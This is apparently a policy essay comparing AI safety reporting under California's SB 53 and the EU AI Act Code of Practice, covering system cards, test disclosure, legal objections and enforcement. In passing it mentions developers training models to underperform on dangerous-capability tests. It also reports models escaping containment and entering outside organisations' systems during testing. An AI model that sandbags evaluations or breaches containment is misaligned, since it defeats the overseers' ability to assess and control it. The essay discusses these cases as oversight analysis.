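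Uncertainty can also change a reader's conclusion. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results helps ensure that the model hasn't seen the answers, but 21 is a small sample. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, its score would be 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who published only the 67% would make readers too confident in the result.

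McCaslin and colleagues also cite companies that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Like the tobacco case, these examples are a better argument for checking reports than for requiring detail alone. Still, detail makes a false report riskier to write, because it gives investigators and employees specific claims to contradict.

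### The case for less

The most serious objection to detailed reports is that they can help attackers, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the "transparency-security trade-off". McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give the dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such statements when scoring reports, so a developer would not lose marks for withholding dangerous details.

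Developers can also publish part of a sensitive test. Anthropic described one private test for Opus 4 as 33 questions about biological weapons, including specific steps toward making them. Readers couldn't tell from this description whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan, but one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have made this clear.

Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. Stating the number of questions or the model version takes little time, because the testers already know both. For shared tests, Reed and colleagues found the human scores in published papers. New human baselines are expensive, though, and companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules.

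Public scores also give developers a reason to design tests that make them look good. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can make a model look safer by testing it only with safeguards switched on. Developers also have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company could train a model to do badly on a well-known virology test without removing the underlying skill. SecureBio tries to prevent this by withholding the solutions to its private tests, giving developers only overall scores, and forbidding them to train on the questions. These precautions limit how much detail a report can give about individual questions, but it can still describe the format, the number of questions and the human comparison.

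The last objection is that nobody reads long documents. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards regularly, skips a lot. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of a 319-page card, only briefly covers the sections that had changed little. The reason given in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but holds no surprises.

This is a good reason to organise the evidence better, but a weaker reason to cut it. Turner concentrated on 16 pages about biology, and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 examined one conclusion. A long card can work well if specialists each read their own part and tell others what they find. OpenAI helps specialists in the GPT-6.2 card by listing the tests for the High and Critical biology thresholds under separate headings.

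### Three disclosure fallacies

Even a detailed report may achieve little if nobody has decided what it is for. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that weaken laws on disclosing training data. The paper did not study reports on catastrophic risk, but each gap has a close parallel in SB 53.

The "specification gap" is the difference between a law's goal and what it makes companies disclose. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information, which doesn't tell a person whether their own information is included. SB 53 requires a summary of risk-assessment results without clearly requiring the threshold used to judge them, so readers may learn a score without knowing what it means.

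The "enforcement gap" arises when nobody can confirm that a disclosure is accurate. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model what data went into it. Dangerous abilities are somewhat easier to check, because an evaluator can run tests similar to the developer's on the released model. But customers usually get a version with safeguards, and the developer's results may come from a version without them.

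The third gap is between publishing information and changing anyone's behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite research that found mandated disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful to most people. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 is more hopeful, since its finding led OpenAI to change the model. But SecureBio told OpenAI privately before release, so the later public report did not prompt the change.

### The free-speech objection

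A more detailed mandate may also be harder to defend in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that parts of a state law on social media probably violated the First Amendment. The law made large platforms report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California asked for the lenient review that courts give to factual, uncontroversial business disclosures. The court refused because the reports would have made companies reveal their views on contested political subjects. It instead applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

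An AI company could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to take a position on a disputed question. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and the state chose the definition of "catastrophic risk". In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court objected to a California requirement that businesses write reports on how their online services might harm children. That requirement looks more like a risk assessment than the hate speech requirement does.

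California has good counterarguments. An SB 53 report describes the company's own product and the tests it ran, and the company chooses its own thresholds and wording. Preventing mass deaths is also about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The result might depend on the item in the report, because "the model scored 0.45 on this test" is a fact, while "the model poses a low risk of catastrophe" is partly an opinion.

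This gives legislators a reason to ask for facts about testing instead of an official danger rating. They could still learn about the developer's reasoning by requiring it to state which threshold it applied and what it decided, since those are facts about the company's conduct. This requirement would be easier to defend than one making companies estimate the chance of a disaster in terms set by the state.

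### Templates, minimum fields and data files

STREAM comes with a three-page template and example answers, so a developer could adopt it for the next release. It would help readers most on biology and chemistry. According to the paper, it could be extended fairly easily to hacking and AI research, but an assessment of loss of control relies on other evidence as well. As is usual with voluntary templates, the companies most willing to adopt it probably need it least.

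Legislators could instead require a few minimum fields for each test that a large developer relies on to decide whether a model is dangerous:

- the test's name, version and number of questions
- the version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- the score, with a range of uncertainty
- a human or other comparison, or the reason for having none
- the result that would have led to a different decision

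These fields would fill most of the gaps in the examples above with little extra work. The main danger is that they would become outdated or lead companies to choose tests that fit the form. Letting developers answer "not applicable", with a reason, would reduce that danger.

Slight evidence suggests that a checklist can influence what developers write down. *MÖVE* (2026), a study for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, whose Swiss developers had designed it with the Act in mind, came first with 38. But the smaller Apertus model scored 32, only one point ahead of several models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The questions also don't concern catastrophic risk.

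A plain-language summary with a technical annex would suit both kinds of reader. The summary might include that the model can help a novice with known biological weapons, and how far it fell short of the threshold for helping experts with new ones. The annex would contain the fields and methods. A summary can mislead even when it is literally true, as Anthropic's public statement about its research speedup did. Requiring the summary to repeat the main result and its threshold would make it harder to mislead readers in this way.

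Machine-readable results would let researchers compare hundreds of tests without copying numbers out of PDFs. Illinois will require large developers to publish their risk summaries in such a format, but this won't make a summary more informative if the developer writes only that it found the risk acceptable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a common format for published test results, but it includes only results that someone has added to the underlying collection, and it doesn't show whether a score is good enough for safety.

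Having one evaluator run the same tests on all models may make them easier to compare than any reporting format would. SecureBio has published a dashboard with biology scores for models from nine companies over more than three years. The same evaluator tests every company's models, so readers don't have to wonder whether one developer chose an easier format. The dashboard can't show why a developer thought a release was acceptable, so it would supplement the minimum fields rather than replace them.

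## The European Union's model reports

In the European Union, a developer sends a detailed safety report on an advanced model to the European Commission's AI Office, which is the regulator, and the public may get only a summary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must also keep technical documentation, but the Act doesn't require a report at release.

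That report comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code.

### Which models need a report

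The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test. The count is also broader, because a recital in the Act includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would need a report in Europe but not under SB 53.

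The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Europe's threshold may soon cover many models that are well behind the most capable ones, some of which California's threshold may miss.

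The report is due when a developer places the model on the EU market. A company that launches in the United States in March and in Europe in April does not have to send the AI Office a report until April. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the model counts as on the market from that point, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original developer is responsible for the model unless the developer has explicitly excluded its use in the EU.

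The American question of whether a model is "substantially modified" mostly doesn't arise in the EU. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that a developer's later changes to a model are part of that model's lifecycle, so they may require an updated report but don't create a new model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone else who modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. If the original figure is unknown, the cutoff can instead be a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Airbnb's hypothetical fine-tuning of Qwen would almost certainly use far less than that, so it wouldn't make Airbnb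 the provider under the European rule. SB 53 is unclear on this point.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory can do less for a model that resembles one already considered safe. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- the model scores no higher than the older one on quick tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from gains too small to increase the risk materially
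- no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk

The developer then needs no outside evaluation for that risk. A new coding model might be exempt from outside testing for biological risk but still need it for hacking.

The older model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out. A developer can therefore compare a new model with one that nobody assessed under the code, provided the developer knows the older model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model can apparently then serve as the reference for the next one, so a series of small gains could add up to a large one without any outside test.

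### What the AI Office receives

The first part of an EU Model Report describes the model, including how the developer trained it, what it can do and how its versions differ. The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. This specification also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. An official can use the specification to tell whether a strange answer is a fault or intended.

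Next, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Readers of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 couldn't tell what result would have crossed its next biology threshold, but the AI Office should be able to learn this from the stated conditions. Signatories also promise to develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable, a condition that SB 53 lacks. However, the developer still writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk itself under the code.

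The risk analysis must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the developer identifies. The developer must supply all relevant test results and explain how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's full ability and, where possible, how humans perform on them. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, which prevents it from choosing only flattering examples. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

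The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, so officials needn't rely on the developer's paraphrase. The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similarly safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and have enough time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for about 16 business days before its release. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

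The last part covers discoveries that could change the risks more widely, such as a new way to improve models or a design that makes a model's written reasoning harder to follow. Some of this information would be valuable to competitors, which helps explain why the full report is confidential.

### Deadline and updates

A signatory must write the report before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office access to it by then. SB 53 sets a similar deadline. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires.

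The code also lets a company delay its model report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for release and any discoveries that change the wider risks. The interim report doesn't have to include test results, so customers could use a model for three weeks before officials see any. The company must still finish its full risk assessment before release.

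A developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident and better testing methods. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. One is for models whose capabilities haven't changed, which is slightly stricter than OpenAI's own exception for models whose capabilities haven't *materially* changed.

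### The public summary

Signatories must publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and it sets no deadline for publication. The better reading is probably that some publication is usually necessary, because outside experts often find problems that a company has missed, and the code requires signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of reducing risk. But a company could argue that the AI Office's access to the full report is enough, and publish nothing.

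A summary must describe, at a high level, the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike a large developer's report in California, the summary doesn't have to cover the role of outside evaluators. If the model is similarly safe or safer, no summary is necessary.

No company appears to have published a document clearly labelled as a summarised Model Report. Companies may be relying on their system cards instead. OpenAI calls its California transparency report a "model report", and the title of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* closely resembles the code's term. Outsiders can't see what the AI Office received, so they can't tell how much either company left out of the public version.

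### Models in internal use

Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must run lighter tests at set points during development and protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a model, the report must describe how they have already used it, including to develop, supervise or test other models.

A company does not need to write a Model Report for a model it keeps internal. OpenAI would not have had to write one in Europe for its shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, just as it did not have to in California. The AI Office might still learn something about such a model from the six-month plans in other reports, or from the company's framework, in which the company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier.

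The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this puts internal testing beyond the Act's reach. The question became pressing after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In the Hugging Face attack, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, the exclusion looks like a weaker defence in the case of Sol because OpenAI had already released it.

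The code's rule on incidents is clearer. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. This rule would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, which California said fell outside its own incident rule.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

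Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their escaped agents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office then asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed. By early December, the AI Office had announced no fine and no order to withdraw a model.

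Kroet (2025) reported that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission continues to accept signatures.

Amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, have mainly changed other duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual explicit images. While the package was still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

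### One release under both systems

Suppose a large developer that has signed the code releases a model in California and the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. With its safeguards off, the model passed the danger threshold on one of two biology tests. An outside evaluator then got past the safeguards, and the company fixed the weakness before release. The table shows what each reader would know that day if the company published only what each system requires.

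| Reader | California | EU, full report on time | EU, permitted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The public report, which might state only that the company tested for biological risk, found it acceptable and used an outside evaluator | Both test results with sample answers, the evaluator's report if available, the reasons for release and the six-month plans | The reasons for release and what would undermine them, with the test results due by 22 March |
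| Rival | The same public report | A high-level summary, or nothing | A high-level summary, or nothing |
| Member of the public | The same public report | A high-level summary, or nothing | A high-level summary, or nothing |

Readers in Europe could open the California report online, so the American laws partly make up for Europe's weak duty to publish. California's officials cannot get the full European report from the AI Office, which must keep it confidential.

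The main advantage of reporting to a regulator is that a company can disclose more without helping attackers or competitors. The company may also be more candid, as Anthropic was about its research speedup in its private risk report. And if it must submit all its relevant results, it can't lawfully submit only a reassuring sentence about a test with alarming results.

However, a confidential report is useful only if officials read and act on it. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit. If officials miss a problem, nobody else can find it in the report, and the public may never learn that they missed it.

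California's system relies much less on expert officials. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on published documents, and other experts could join the argument within days. But outside groups and experts depend on how much the company chooses to publish, and they can't require it to answer questions.

The two systems could work well together, because a company that has written the full European report can produce a good public summary with little extra work. The AI Office could then compare the summary with the full text and ask the company to correct anything misleading. It already has the power to request the necessary information, but it would also need the staff to review it.
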